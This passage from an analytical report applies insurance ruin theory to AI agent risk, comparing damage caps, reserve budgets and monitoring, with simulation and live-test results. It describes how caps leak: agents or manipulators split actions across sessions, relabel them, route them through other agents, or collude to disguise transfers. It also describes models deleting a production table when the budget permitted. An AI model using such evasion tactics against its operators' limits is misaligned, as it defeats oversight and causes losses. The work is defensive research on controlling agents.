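The third objection seems too broad. Insurers hold capital against fires and deaths, which no payment reverses, and their solvency depends on whether they can pay the claims. One of Nagaraj and Lee's examples of irreversible harm is a payment that the company can't recover. If an agent sends $80,000 to the wrong person, the company can absorb the $80,000 from revenue like any other loss.

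However, a company's ability to pay doesn't protect the people it harms. A company that leaks medical records may compensate the patients and remain solvent, but the records stay public. Whether the model fits this harm depends on whether it describes the company's ruin or the patients'.

Insurers evidently expect to cover some of these losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that policies explicitly covering AI agents could reach billions of dollars for a single enterprise by 2030, if the industry works together to make agents more insurable. It finds that most of the risk currently sits unpriced in existing policies. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) tries to translate agents' observed behaviour into the loss figures needed for an insurance contract.

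Even proponents of reserves treat some actions differently. Hao-Hsuan Chen, whose software prices agents' actions against a reserve budget, distinguishes a database change that can be undone from the deletion of a whole table. An action that binds an outside party, such as filing a legal document, belongs to a separate class even if it also involves money. Chen argues that a monetary loss can be priced, but that no budget can price unilaterally reversing an obligation to someone else. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) adds a premium for irreversible actions.

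Nagaraj and Lee accept that ordinary controls work well on reversible harm that agents don't all cause at once. When they measure a group of agents' exposure, they subtract protective capacity from possible harm only if the harm is reversible. Their argument is therefore compatible with using the accumulation model for some harms and not others.

| Harm | What absorbs it | Suitable model |
|---|---|---|
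| Downtime, or lost data with a working backup | Engineers' time | Accumulation |
| Mistaken refunds and payments | Revenue | Accumulation |
| Leaked customer records | Revenue covers compensation, but nothing reverses the leak | Accumulation for the company's costs; no recovery for the leak itself |
| Deaths | Nothing | Every miss is a catastrophe |

The first two rows probably cover most incidents in which coding agents do damage today, since Tang and colleagues found very little damage that was hard to reverse.

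For harms in the last row, both u and r are zero and the catastrophic share, q, is 1. A company can then lower the risk only by running fewer episodes, making attempts rarer or catching more of them. With 100 attempts a year at such a harm, it would need to catch 99.99% of them to keep its yearly risk at 1%. Removing the agent's ability to cause the harm is probably easier than building a monitor that good.

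## Damage caps and how they fail

A company that can't repair damage quickly can still cap how much damage its agents are able to cause. The cap protects the company even when monitoring misses an attempt to cause harm.

### Three kinds of cap

A damage cap can apply to one action, one episode, or everything all the agents do in a given period.

| Cap | Example | Insurer's counterpart | What can still go wrong |
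|---|---|---|---|
| Per action | A $100 limit on each refund | Per-claim limit | Many small refunds |
| Per episode | Credentials for one project only, or a time limit | Per-claim limit, with the episode as the claim | Many episodes failing together |
| Cumulative | A monthly budget shared by all agents | Aggregate limit | Losses that the budget undercounts |

A damage cap on an AI agent has to prevent damage beyond the limit, whereas an insurer's limit only determines who pays for it. If a fire does $3 million of damage and the policy pays at most $1 million, the owner bears the other $2 million.

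A time limit also makes harmful attempts rarer. If each step has a 0.1% chance of a harmful action, cutting an episode from 100 steps to 50 lowers the chance of at least one harmful action from 9.5% to 4.9%.

### Capping, preventing and reversing

Nagaraj and Lee break expected harm into the probability of a harmful action, its severity if it happens, and its "blast radius", meaning the records, accounts, systems or dollars it can reach. Each factor has its own remedy. If an agent might wrongly delete customer accounts, a check that rejects the deletion prevents the harm, credentials that reach only 100 accounts cap it, and restoring the accounts from a backup reverses it.

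Some software for agents prevents damage or recovers from it, and a company could easily mistake either for a cap. *Cordon* (Zheng Chen and colleagues, 2026) prevents damage by making an agent's changes in a shadow copy and holding back outgoing actions until it has checked the whole task. In the ruin model, this raises c. SagaLLM, which *POLAR* (2026) describes in a review of earlier work, is a recovery system. It prepares a compensating action for each step and runs these in reverse order after a failure.

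Unlike a cap, reversal is also limited by whether an action's effects can be undone. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, sorts their tools by how completely someone can undo the effects. One level covers actions where the software can restore the agent's own state but can't take back effects already visible outside the system.

### Why small caps add up to large losses

If a company limits the damage from each of 1,000 agents to $10,000, it can still lose $10 million, twice the fictional company's reserve. A single cause that affects every agent could produce a loss that large, but independent mistakes almost never would, since the fictional company expects only 10 misses a year.

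In *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026), Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulate a company that can tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable loss in a day. It has fifty purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000. When a price alert prompts them all to buy at once, every order is within the agent's own limits, but the total loss exceeds the company's limit in all 300 runs and averages 2.4 times that limit. The individual limits are enough to keep the total loss within the company's limit when there are ten agents, but with 1,000 agents the loss is 48 times the limit.

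A shared budget fixes this in the simulation. Before each order goes through, the software charges 52% of the order's value to the budget, a cautious estimate of what the company couldn't recover. It refuses any order that would take the total charged above $250,000. Losses stayed within that limit in all 300 runs. They averaged only 48% of it because a typical order lost a quarter of its value rather than 52%.

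Stopping the agents once losses reach the limit works less well. When the company saw losses instantly, they reached 1.03 times the limit. When the information was delayed by as long as the buying spree lasted, they reached 2.2 times the limit, because the agents had already placed the orders by the time the company saw the losses.

Agents that start other agents raise the same problem. *Bounded Agents* (2026) shows that giving each sub-agent narrower permissions than its parent isn't enough to limit the damage. Each sub-agent must also inherit the total of how much of the cap its parent has already used, and the software must update that total before every action. Sub-agents working in parallel would need to share one total, or each could use the same remaining allowance.

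A monthly budget that resets on the first of the month lets agents lose the full amount on the last day of one month and again the next morning. A rolling window, which counts the past 30 days, prevents this. Unrepaired damage can never exceed a rolling cap if the company starts with no backlog and can repair at least that much damage in the same period. The fictional company repairs $1 million a year, so a rolling annual cap of $1 million would rule out ruin as long as the cap held.

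Software can rarely predict which actions will do damage, so a cap has to limit what agents *could* lose, and most of that amount comes from legitimate transactions. If the agents issue $20 million of proper refunds a year, a $1 million budget that counts refunds at face value would run out in less than three weeks. A workable budget has to count risky actions more heavily than safe ones.

### How Chen's interface charges for actions

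Hao-Hsuan Chen designed such a charging system in two papers of May 2026, one on the mathematics and one on the software and experiments. The software in *Insuring Every Action* handles each action in three steps:

1. **Quote.** It puts the proposed action into one of seven classes: reading, adding data, changing data, destroying data, small payments, large payments, and commitments to outsiders. It then looks up a fixed safe alternative, such as a draft in place of a payment, and estimates a charge. Reading, adding data and small payments are free.
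2. **Bind.** If the charge fits the remaining budget, the software reserves that amount and issues a token for this action alone. Otherwise, it uses the safe alternative or asks a person. Two agents that share a budget can't both reserve the same money.
3. **Commit.** The action runs only if the token still matches the state of the system. If something relevant has changed, the software has to quote again.

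The agent never holds the password to the database or the payment system, so it can only propose actions.

The charge is the risk of taking the action minus the risk of taking the safe alternative. In the mathematical paper, Chen's main way of valuing a risky loss L is

(1/γ) × log E[e^(γL)]

where a larger γ means more caution. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of losing $10,000 and its safe alternative loses nothing. With γ at 1/5,000 per dollar, the charge is about $310, compared with an expected loss of $100.

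This formula uses the same exponential average as the adjustment coefficient, R. In the Cramér–Lundberg model, if a month's damage valued this way is no more than a month's recovery, then R is at least γ, so the ruin probability is at most e^(−γu).

### Splitting an action into smaller ones

An agent, or someone manipulating it, might avoid a charge by splitting one large action into many small ones. Chen's no-splitting theorem rules this out within one "boundary", such as one type of action by one legal entity in one currency over a rolling period. The software keeps a running total, E, of the exposure within the boundary. An action that adds e to the total pays

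Φ(E + e) − Φ(E)

where Φ gives the total charge for any amount of exposure. When the charges for a series of actions are added up, everything cancels except the final value of Φ minus the starting value. Ten small actions therefore cost exactly as much as one large action with the same total.

In Chen's experiments without this rule, a $500 refund carried a charge of 675 and exceeded the budget of 500, but ten $50 coupons all went out with no charge because each counted as a small payment. The revised rule charges 1.5 times the total exposure above $50, so the first coupon still carries no charge and the other nine add 75 each, for the same total of 675. With a budget of 500, however, seven coupons would go out before the next one exceeded the budget. Chen therefore calculates the charge for the whole bundle before any of it runs, which presumably requires the software to recognise that the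 coupons belong together.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the software tracks all exposure within the boundary and updates the total before it prices the next action. Second, the risk depends on past actions only through that total and through outside conditions that nobody can reset by opening a new session or relabelling an action. Chen says the second assumption fails by default in naive designs.

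Several kinds of splitting remain possible, because the theorem covers only one boundary at a time:

- spreading actions over several sessions or related companies
- giving equivalent actions different labels
- routing actions through other agents
- choosing an order of actions that does more harm than the total suggests

A follow-up paper, *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), addresses the first three from an insurer's point of view. In its example, the company operating an agent splits $1,000 of refunds into ten parts of $100, each under a new session, a new label or another agent. The contract doesn't charge for the first $100 of each part, so the company pays nothing. If the contract instead charges for the combined total, the company owes $500 however it divides the refunds.

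This second theorem follows almost directly from the rule that the contract charges for the total. The theorem assumes the insurer can discover that all ten parts come from the same company, which is the hard part in practice. The paper also doesn't cover operators who manipulate the data used to set the charges, and it shows that no finite penalty can deter a profitable lie that nobody can detect.

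### What the budget guarantees

In Chen's budget theorem, the software runs an action only if a cautious estimate of its charge fits the remaining budget, and then subtracts that estimate. The estimates for completed actions therefore never add up to more than the starting budget. If *every* estimate is at least as high as the true charge with probability at least 1 − δ, then the total of the true charges also stays within the budget with probability at least 1 − δ.

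The theorem limits charges, not losses, so an action charged $310 can still lose $10,000. *Insuring Every Action* makes the stronger claim that actual losses stay within the amounts reserved, but this requires each action's reserve to almost certainly cover its loss.

The "almost certainly" requirement becomes very strict over millions of actions. Chen divides an overall error allowance equally among the steps. If a company allowed a 5% chance of error over 10 million actions, each reserve could have at most a five-in-a-billion chance of falling short. The company would then have to reserve the full $10,000 for the action with a 1% chance of losing that amount.

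A five-in-a-billion risk is also extremely hard to estimate, especially because standard calibration methods can fail when an agent changes its behaviour in response to the charges. If an estimate is too low, neither guarantee limits how large the loss could be.

### How much usefulness caps cost

Chen tested the interface in four environments and measured how much of the agents' requested authority it released at each budget. For customer service, this was a share weighted toward riskier and more expensive actions. The retail and airline cases replayed public records from a test called τ-bench.

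| Environment | Cases | Budget to release half | Budget to release 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer refunds | 5 simulated scenarios | 289 | 867 |
| Retail service | 30 recorded runs | 576 | 1,079 |
| Airline service | 30 recorded runs | 1,014 | Not reached |
| Database maintenance | 360 recorded runs | 6,457 | Not reached |

The 22-fold range mostly reflects the charge for the most dangerous action in each environment. Deleting a database table has a charge of roughly 6,400, while no single action in the refund scenarios has a charge that high. A company that set one budget for every team would either prevent the database agents from doing much or leave the refund agents practically unrestricted.

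The refund simulation shows the trade-off most clearly. It counts wrongly refusing a legitimate customer as a loss, so blocking everything isn't automatically the best result.

| Control | Authority released | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $302 |
| Fixed limit per action | 75% | $287 |
| Budget of 700 | 77% | $147 |
| Budget of 400 | 63% | $52 |
| Budget of 100 | 20% | $13 |

The fixed limit took away a quarter of the agents' authority and barely reduced losses. A budget of 700 allowed slightly more authority than the fixed limit, with about half the loss, so the design of a cap can matter as much as how strict it is. The simulation used only five invented scenarios, so the exact figures mean little outside it.

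For the database agents, a small increase in the budget raised losses from zero to nearly the level seen without any control. Up to a budget of 5,500, the software allowed no action that carried a charge, and losses were zero. At 6,250, the average loss was $227. At 6,500, the budget was large enough to allow deleting a table, 53% of runs did so, and the average loss rose to $947, compared with about $1,075 without any control. Almost no budget let the agents do a lot of useful work and only a little damage. It would probably be better to handle table deletion separately and give the agents a normal budget for everything else.

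Chen also ran a live test in which GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 worked on a real Postgres database. One task was to retire a table that looked unused but wasn't, and the other was to clear out rows marked as stale. Each model did each task five times under each of five combinations of control and budget, for a total of 150 runs.

With a budget of 500, the interface prevented the whole loss in all 30 runs, $1,350 on the first task and $700 on the second. The harmful actions carried charges in the thousands, so they couldn't have fit within the budget. The result shows that the software enforces its limits on these tasks, but it is little evidence about whether the charges are right.

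With a budget of 6,500, the two GPT models deleted the table in all five runs and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two. The loss under a cap therefore depends on the model as well as the limit. After a first refusal at the low budget, the models proposed between 1.0 and 2.4 more chargeable actions on average. Each proposal is another chance for the software to misclassify an action.

None of these experiments measures usefulness directly, because they measure the share of authority released rather than the share of tasks completed. Refusing an unnecessary deletion doesn't hurt the task, but refusing the last step of a booking may waste all the work before it. The replayed records also can't show whether an agent would have found a safer way to finish after a refusal.

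Routine work fared better in the purchasing simulation. When the budget equaled the company's limit, all the routine orders before the price alert went through, but only 14% of the orders in the rush that followed did. Half that budget still let 93% of routine orders through. The main disruption came after the rush, when ordinary orders had to wait for the depleted budget to refill. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler recovered most of this lost work by letting an authority approve a limited number of extra orders, which added $75,000 of recorded exposure.

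A cap can also make agents more useful by reducing the need for supervision. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) accepts that tighter containment limits what an agent can do, but argues that the sandbox around OpenAI's Codex makes its fully automatic mode possible. A company might reasonably prefer an agent that works alone within narrow limits to one that needs approval for every command.

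### The cap leak rate

The cap leak rate, ε, is the share of misses for which the cap fails. If the cap is below the reserve and is equally likely to fail for every miss, the catastrophic share falls from q to εq. The fictional company expects 10 misses a year, of which 1 in 1,000 would cost more than the reserve without a cap. A $1 million cap that failed 5% of the time would cut the company's yearly chance of ruin from a single miss from about 1% to 0.05%.

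However, leaks may be much more common among the worst misses. If the cap failed only for the 1 miss in 1,000 whose damage would exceed the reserve, ε would be 0.1%, but the cap would do nothing to prevent ruin by a single failure. A company that tests its caps only on ordinary errors could find a low leak rate and still have no protection against failures large enough to ruin it.

Caps can fail when the software misclassifies an action. In one of Chen's tests, an agent sent a command to delete a table through a general-purpose database tool. The software treated it as an ordinary outside commitment, with a charge of 230 instead of 1,000, so the deletion went ahead on a budget of 500. Reading the command itself before setting the charge fixed this. The interface does not protect against stolen credentials or a compromised program that carries out the actions.

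Caps can also leak because the price is wrong. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler deliberately introduced several such errors into their shared budget:

- When colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable, losses exceeded the limit in 77% of runs.
- When every charge was half what it should have been, this happened in 32% of runs.
- When the event that triggered the rush also cut the average recoverable share from 75% to 25%, it happened in 59% of runs, although the budget's own records showed no problem. Raising the charges during the rush helped only if the software reacted almost at once.

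These percentages are shares of simulated runs, so they don't estimate ε. They do suggest that setting charges too low is more dangerous than setting them too high, because the resulting losses go unnoticed, while people notice when useful work stops. Still, high charges can block a lot of work. At four times the correct charge, the agents completed only 5% of the orders they proposed, by value.

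Evidence from real deployments is limited to incidents. Most of the incidents Bouke examined involved failed isolation, but we can't tell from failures alone how often isolation holds.

### Harms without a natural cap

Spending has an obvious unit to limit. Some other harms don't, or they become unlimited once they begin:

- **Disclosed secrets.** A limit on how many records an agent can read also limits how many people a leak affects. But a single password may open a whole system, and others can copy whatever they find there. Replacing the password stops further access only after someone notices the leak.
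- **Deaths and serious injuries.** A company can limit how many people an agent's actions could affect. If even one death counts as a catastrophe, no cap above zero is low enough.
- **Commitments to other people.** A spending limit doesn't bound what a company may owe under a contract that an agent accepts in its name.
- **Dangerous information.** Once an agent has published instructions for a cyberattack, the damage depends on how many people use them.

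Chen's interface doesn't count reads against an agent's reserve budget, though it keeps a separate record of them for privacy reviews. An agent could therefore read an entire customer database without using any of its budget. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest separate budgets for harms that have no common unit, such as exposed data and downtime, but they don't test this. Keeping secrets out of the agent's reach protects them more dependably than a budget does.

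## When a damage cap beats better detection

A company with limited money for safety can spend it on catching more attempts or on capping the damage from the attempts it misses. When misses are few but the worst of them are very large, a cap below the reserve reduces the risk of ruin far more than better detection does. Better detection helps more when ordinary misses are numerous enough to use up the reserve by themselves.

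### When repair comes too late

The comparison is simplest over a period too short for any repair. Suppose a company expects one miss in that period, and 1% of misses cost more than the whole reserve. Suppose also, pessimistically, that the other 99% each cost a tenth of the reserve. The risk of ruin is then about 1%, almost all of it from a single large miss.

Cutting misses tenfold lowers the risk of ruin to 0.1%. Capping each loss at a tenth of the reserve lowers it much further. Ten capped losses would exactly use up the reserve, so ruin takes 11 misses. If the company expects one miss, the chance of 11 or more is about 1 in 100 million.

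However, the same cap does not help if the company expects 20 misses. It will almost certainly have more than ten, so its risk is about 99% with or without the cap. Cutting misses tenfold would lower the risk to 2%.

The table repeats the calculation for a cap that leaks 1% of the time.

| Expected misses | Neither measure | Tenfold fewer misses | Leaky cap | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.10% | 0.010% | 0.001% |
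| 4 | 4.2% | 0.40% | 0.32% | 0.004% |
| 5 | 6.1% | 0.50% | 1.4% | 0.005% |
| 20 | 99% | 2.0% | 99% | 0.02% |

The cap is better than improved detection up to about four expected misses, and worse from five upwards. In the last row, the cap alone achieves nothing, but adding it to better detection cuts the remaining risk about a hundredfold.

Ordinary misses usually cost much less than the cap, so the cap is useful at higher volumes than the table suggests. The fictional company expects 10 misses a year, costing $50,000 each on average, and has a reserve of $5 million. With a cap of $1 million, it would take at least six misses to ruin the company. Suppose its entire expected damage of $500,000 a year came in losses just large enough for six to exceed the reserve. It would then expect 0.6 such losses a year, and the chance of six or more would be about 0.004%, even with no repairs. If the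 company instead raised its catch rate from 90% to 95%, it would still have a 0.5% chance of being ruined by a single failure.

### The break-even leak rate

With the leaky cap and one expected miss, nearly all the remaining risk comes from leaks. A cap with leak rate ε leaves a fraction ε of the original risk from single large failures. Raising the catch rate from c to c′ leaves a fraction (1 − c′)/(1 − c). If accumulation is negligible, the cap is therefore better when

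ε < (1 − c′)/(1 − c)

A damage cap beats better detection only if its leak rate, meaning how often the cap fails, is lower than the share of misses that would remain after detection improves. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 95% leaves half of the misses, so a cap that fails almost half the time would still be the better choice. Raising it from 90% to 99% leaves a tenth of them, so the cap would have to fail less than 10% of the time.

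If accumulation matters, the cap has less room for error. Let A be the risk that capped losses add up to ruin, and μ the expected number of misses. The condition becomes

ε < (1 − c′)/(1 − c) − A/(μq)

when these risks are small. With four expected misses in the example above, A is 0.28% and μq is 4%. The break-even leak rate against a tenfold cut in misses falls from 10% to about 3%.

The relevant ε is again the leak rate among misses that would otherwise exceed the reserve. Tests on ordinary errors may understate this rate.

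The rule also ignores that tighter caps block useful work and that catching more attempts usually means more false alarms. Still, if a monitor already catches 90% of attempts, cutting its misses tenfold is hard because it would have to catch 99%. A cap only has to hold in nine out of ten of the worst cases to match that improvement.

### When the company repairs damage as it goes

With recovery, Lundberg's bound, e^(−Ru), allows a similar comparison, because a cap on damage guarantees a minimum value for R. *On the Maximisation of the Adjustment Coefficient under Proportional Reinsurance* (Hald and Schmidli, 2004) gives a sufficient condition for R to exist, and capped damage always meets this condition when the load is below 1.

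A standard textbook argument then uses only the load and the cap:

1. For any positive number y, e^y − 1 is at most y × e^y, because the exponential curve between 0 and y is never steeper than e^y.
2. No loss exceeds M, so e^(RX) − 1 is at most RX × e^(RM).
3. Averaging over X and using the equation that defines R gives rR ≤ λ(1 − c) × Rm × e^(RM). Dividing by rR leaves 1 ≤ ρe^(RM).
4. Therefore e^(−RM) is at most ρ. Raising both sides to the power u/M gives

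ψ(u) ≤ ρ^(u/M)

Better detection lowers ρ, the base of this expression, while a tighter cap raises the exponent, the number of maximum-size losses the reserve can cover.

Halving the damage cap M lowers the bound more than halving the number of misses only if the load ρ is below one half. Halving the misses changes the bound from ρ^(u/M) to (ρ/2)^(u/M). Halving the cap while the load stays the same changes it to ρ^(2u/M), or (ρ²)^(u/M), and ρ² is less than ρ/2 only when ρ is below 0.5. At a load of exactly 0.5, with a reserve u of 10 units and a cap of 2, either change lowers the bound from 3.1% to 0.1%.

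The break-even load depends on the size of the improvement. Tightening the cap is better than improving detection below a load of about 37% for small percentage changes and below about 77% for tenfold changes.

A tighter cap usually lowers the load too, because it reduces the average damage. If halving the cap also halves the mean damage, the bound becomes (ρ/2)^(2u/M), which is lower than the bound from halving the misses at any load.

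### Checking the bound against exact figures

The bound can be far above the true probability, so a ranking based on it could be wrong. We can check the ranking using the earlier baseline company, which has exponentially distributed damage averaging 1 unit and a reserve of 10 units. In the last column, only the company's catch rate changes, from 95% to 91%, which raises the load to 0.9.

| Change | Ruin probability, load 0.5 | Ruin probability, load 0.9 |
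|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34% | 33% |
| Half as many misses | 0.014% | 0.18% |
| Cap of 2 units per miss | 0.0026% | 2.7% |
| Every loss half as large | 0.000008% | 0.0008% |
| Half as many misses and a cap of 2 units | 0.000003% | 0.0009% |

The rows with a cap use the Cramér–Lundberg approximation, an exponential formula that Hald and Schmidli also give. It is accurate to the digits shown. As before, these are textbook ruin probabilities, not yearly risks.

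Halving every loss lowers the risk to below 1 in 10 million at the lower load. This has the same effect as both halving the number of misses and doubling the reserve, because each loss then uses half as much of the reserve. But few real measures would shrink every loss this evenly.

The cap of 2 units is more realistic. It affects only the 13.5% of misses that would have caused more damage than that, but at a load of 0.5 it reduces the risk about five times as much as halving the misses. At a load of 0.9, halving the misses is about 15 times better than the cap. At that load, the company repairs damage only slightly faster than it arrives, and most of the damage comes from losses the cap doesn't reduce.

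With the cap of 2 units, the load falls from 0.5 to 0.43 and the simple bound is 1.5%, far above the true probability of 0.0026%. The bound is more useful as a guarantee when a company knows little about its damage beyond the average and the maximum.

### Removing the same amount of average damage

Halving the misses and capping losses at 2 units remove different amounts of damage, so it is also worth comparing measures that remove the same amount. The cap of 2 units takes away 13.5% of the baseline company's average damage. Other measures could do the same:

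| Way of removing 13.5% of average damage | R | Ruin probability |
|---|---|---|
| Catch more misses at random | 0.57 | 0.15% |
| Reduce every loss by 13.5% | 0.66 | 0.06% |
| Catch every miss above 3.5 units and no others | 0.83 | 0.014% |
| Cap every loss at 2 units | 1.00 | 0.0026% |

The cap does best, even against a monitor that perfectly picks out the largest losses. R depends on the average of e^(RX), which rises more and more steeply as X grows, so removing a unit of damage from a large loss lowers this average more than removing one from a small loss. The cap removes only the damage above its limit. A monitor that catches a large loss also prevents the first 2 units of damage, which added less to the risk.

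Insurers have a long-standing version of this result. In excess-of-loss reinsurance, another insurer pays the part of each claim above a fixed amount, which caps the first insurer's loss on that claim. *The optimal reinsurance strategy* (Centeno and Guerra, 2010) cites Gerber (1979), Bowers and colleagues (1987) and others for results showing that this is the best form of cover for individual claims. *Optimal Dividend, Reinsurance and Capital-Injection Strategies for Collaborating Business Lines* (2025) finds that it is also the best choice in a model where two business lines can combine it with proportional cover, in which the reinsurer pays a fixed share of every claim.

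Waters (1983) studied how much risk an insurer should keep in *Some mathematical aspects of reinsurance*. According to Hald and Schmidli, he proved that under mild conditions, as the retention changes, R rises to a single peak and then falls. Beyond some point, an insurer gives up more in premiums for reinsurance than it gains in protection. A company running agents probably faces a similar limit, because a very tight cap could block profitable work and so reduce the revenue available for repairs.

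The classical results favouring excess-of-loss cover assume that its price depends only on the average loss it removes. Centeno and Guerra point out that this is unrealistic. They cite a study by Froot (2001) of more than 4,000 layers of catastrophe reinsurance, which found that reinsurers charge proportionally more for higher layers. If the price also rises with the variance of the losses removed, a flat cap is no longer ideal. *Optimal Reinsurance under the Mean-Variance Premium Principle* (2020) shows that in this case the amount of a claim the insurer should keep rises with the claim's size, but no faster than a logarithm.

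For AI agents, the equivalent question is whether it costs more to prevent a dollar of expected damage from rare large failures than from common small ones. Preventing the large failures may cost less when one permission accounts for most of them. For example, removing an agent's ability to delete production databases could be cheaper than building a monitor that judges every command. But if the agent needs that permission for its work, keeping it and improving detection may be worth the higher risk.

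### Heavy-tailed damage

The case for a cap is strongest when damage has a heavy tail, meaning that very large losses are rare but not extremely rare. The usual mathematical model of such a tail is a *subexponential* distribution. *A note on Veraverbeke's theorem* (2014) defines this as a distribution where the chance that n losses add up to more than a very large amount is about n times the chance that a single loss exceeds that amount. An enormous total therefore almost always comes from one enormous loss.

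Insurers use one such distribution, the lognormal, for car claims. *Two-dimensional ruin probability for subexponential claim size* (2017) says that subexponential distributions also describe earthquakes, storms and terrorist attacks. We don't know whether damage from AI agents follows a similar pattern, but it seems plausible for agents with broad access to valuable systems.

Subexponential damage has no adjustment coefficient, so Lundberg's bound doesn't apply. A different approximation replaces it when the reserve is large:

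ψ(u) ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1/m) × ∫ P(X > x) dx, integrated from u to infinity

*Ruin Probabilities for Risk Process in a Regime Switching Environment* (2021) attributes this result to Pakes (1975) and to Embrechts and Veraverbeke (1982).

The formula follows from a rough argument. On average, the company's balance grows by r(1 − ρ) per unit of time, so a single loss at time t causes ruin if it exceeds u + r(1 − ρ)t. Misses arrive at rate λ(1 − c), and adding up the chance of such a loss over all future times gives the formula. The argument leaves out ruin from an accumulation of smaller losses, which becomes relatively unimportant when reserves are large.

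Better detection changes only the factor ρ/(1 − ρ) in front of the integral. Reducing the load ρ from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers this factor from 1 to 1/3, and when the load is small, halving the misses roughly halves the risk. The integral depends on the size of the losses, which random detection doesn't change. A cap below the reserve makes the integral zero, and the remaining risk comes from capped losses adding up.

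For example, suppose the chance that a miss causes more than x units of damage is 1/(1 + x)², which gives an average of 1 unit per miss. With a load of 0.5 and a reserve of 100 units, the formula gives a ruin probability of about 1%, compared with about 1 in 10²² if damage is exponentially distributed. Halving the misses lowers the heavy-tailed risk only to about 0.33%.

A cap of 10 units reduces the load to about 0.45, which puts the ruin probability below 0.04% by the bound ρ^(u/M). Replacing the second step of the argument with the inequality e^(RX) − 1 ≤ (X/M)(e^(RM) − 1) tightens the bound to below 1 in a million. To match this through detection alone, the company would have to cut its misses about 7,000-fold.

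This advantage again depends on the leak rate. If the cap fails for 1% of misses, regardless of their size, those losses keep their heavy tail and the ruin probability returns to about 0.01%. That is still about a hundred times lower than with no cap, but much higher than with a cap that never leaks.

#### How many large losses it takes

When heavy-tailed damage is capped, ruin typically comes from the smallest number of large losses that can together exceed the reserve. *Sample-path large deviations for Lévy processes and random walks with Weibull increments* (2017) calls this "the principle of the minimal number of big jumps".

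*Sample Path Large Deviations for Lévy Processes and Random Walks* (2016) shows what this means for power-law tails, like the one in the example above, when the reserve, the cap and the length of the period all grow in proportion. Without a cap, making the reserve and the period ten times larger cuts the risk in the example about tenfold. With a cap at 40% of the reserve, ruin takes three large losses, and the same change cuts the risk about 1,000-fold. The cap multiplies the exponent of the power law by the number of large losses needed.

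Some Weibull distributions are also heavy-tailed, but for these the most likely route to ruin is slightly different. It is as many full-size losses as fit within the reserve, plus a smaller one that uses up the rest. *Sample-Path Large Deviations for Lévy Processes and Random Walks with Lognormal Increments* (2024) studies the corresponding problem for lognormal losses and links it to the insolvency of insurers with reinsurance.

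### Can detection replace prevention against irreversible harm?

The theorem by Nagaraj and Lee goes further than any of the comparisons so far, since it rules out detection altogether as a substitute for preventing irreversible harm. It concerns the average loss in the worst episodes, such as the worst 1%, and its proof is short:

1. Financial harm has a recoverable part and an irreversible part. Review and reversal reduce only the recoverable part.
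2. Unlimited spending on review and reversal can bring the recoverable part close to zero, but the irreversible part stays the same.
3. If each irreversible loss costs at least θ and occurs in a share p of episodes, the average loss in the worst share s of episodes is at least θ × p/s, or θ if p is larger than s.

If this minimum is above what the company can tolerate, the company has to prevent some of the irreversible actions. It can calculate the minimum before it designs any monitoring.

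Nagaraj and Lee also prove a version for agents that run continuously. Irreversible actions arrive at a rate Λ that no monitor can change, and each takes no time to complete. The chance of at least one such action by time T is 1 − e^(−ΛT), regardless of how many monitors the company has or how quickly they react. This is the ruin model's ordinary formula for the chance of at least one catastrophe, with the catch rate set to zero.

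#### Testing the assumption

Both results assume that monitoring can't stop an irreversible action. This is true of a monitor that reads a run after it ends, but not of one that checks each command before it executes.

Nagaraj and Lee don't make this assumption in their own first simulation. Reviewers there can block irreversible transfers and stop 90% of the harmful actions they review. But review alone never reduces irreversible catastrophes below about 6.6 per 10,000 episodes, or about 660 a year at a million episodes a year. To reduce this to one per century, review would have to let through 66,000 times fewer. The parameters are invented, but the simulation shows that even detection that can stop irreversible harm can be far from good enough at scale.

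Delays are harder to classify as either detection or prevention. Nagaraj and Lee recognise that their result weakens if an action takes time to become final. They count a mandatory settlement delay as prevention because it changes what the agent can do. But holding every payment for a day prevents nothing unless somebody notices the bad payments during that day, so the benefit comes from the delay and detection together.

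They include limits on an agent's reach among the measures that fail against irreversible harm, but they count a hard limit on trade size as prevention if the trading system enforces it before the order goes out. Both are caps, and the difference is whether the cap takes effect before the action.

In their earlier example, irreversible losses occur in up to 0.59% of episodes. Ignoring other losses, a hard limit of about $4,200 on each irreversible payment would keep the average loss in the worst 1% of episodes within the company's $2,500 tolerance. The company wouldn't have to prevent such payments entirely. A cap works only for harm whose size can be limited, unlike a death.

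The theorem is therefore a good argument against relying on monitors that react after the event, but a weaker one against monitoring in general. Whether a company can rely on detection to prevent irreversible harm depends on whether its monitor can block the harmful action and how many attempts the monitor faces.

### How caps and detection reinforce each other

Without a cap, halving the number of misses roughly halves the risk from single large failures. If a cap means that ruin takes 11 misses, the same halving reduces the risk much more, because each miss becomes less likely. For a company that expects one miss and has no recovery, the reduction is about 1,300-fold.

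The baseline company with recovery shows the same pattern. Halving its misses cuts the risk of ruin 24-fold without a cap and about 760-fold with a cap of 2 units. The cap also reduces the risk more when detection is better, by about 130-fold at the original number of misses and about 4,000-fold at half that number.

Leaks, the misses that get past the cap, limit this benefit. Once they account for most of the remaining risk, halving the misses only halves the risk, and so does halving the leak rate. The company should then improve whichever costs less to improve. Before that point, a company with few misses and no cap will usually gain most by adding a cap. A company whose load is close to 1 first needs to reduce its misses or repair damage faster.

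In economics, self-protection makes losses rarer and self-insurance makes them smaller. *Self-protection and self-insurance for general risk models via a BSDE approach* (2025) studies how to choose both over time. It finds that if the underlying rate of claims is constant, the best plan can be a schedule set in advance.

In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the cheapest acceptable design is also a mixture. Prevention costs about four times as much per unit as review, but the design still makes about 99% of the irreversible actions impossible. It includes substantial review and reversal as well, because other kinds of harm would otherwise exceed the company's limits.

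## When failures are not independent

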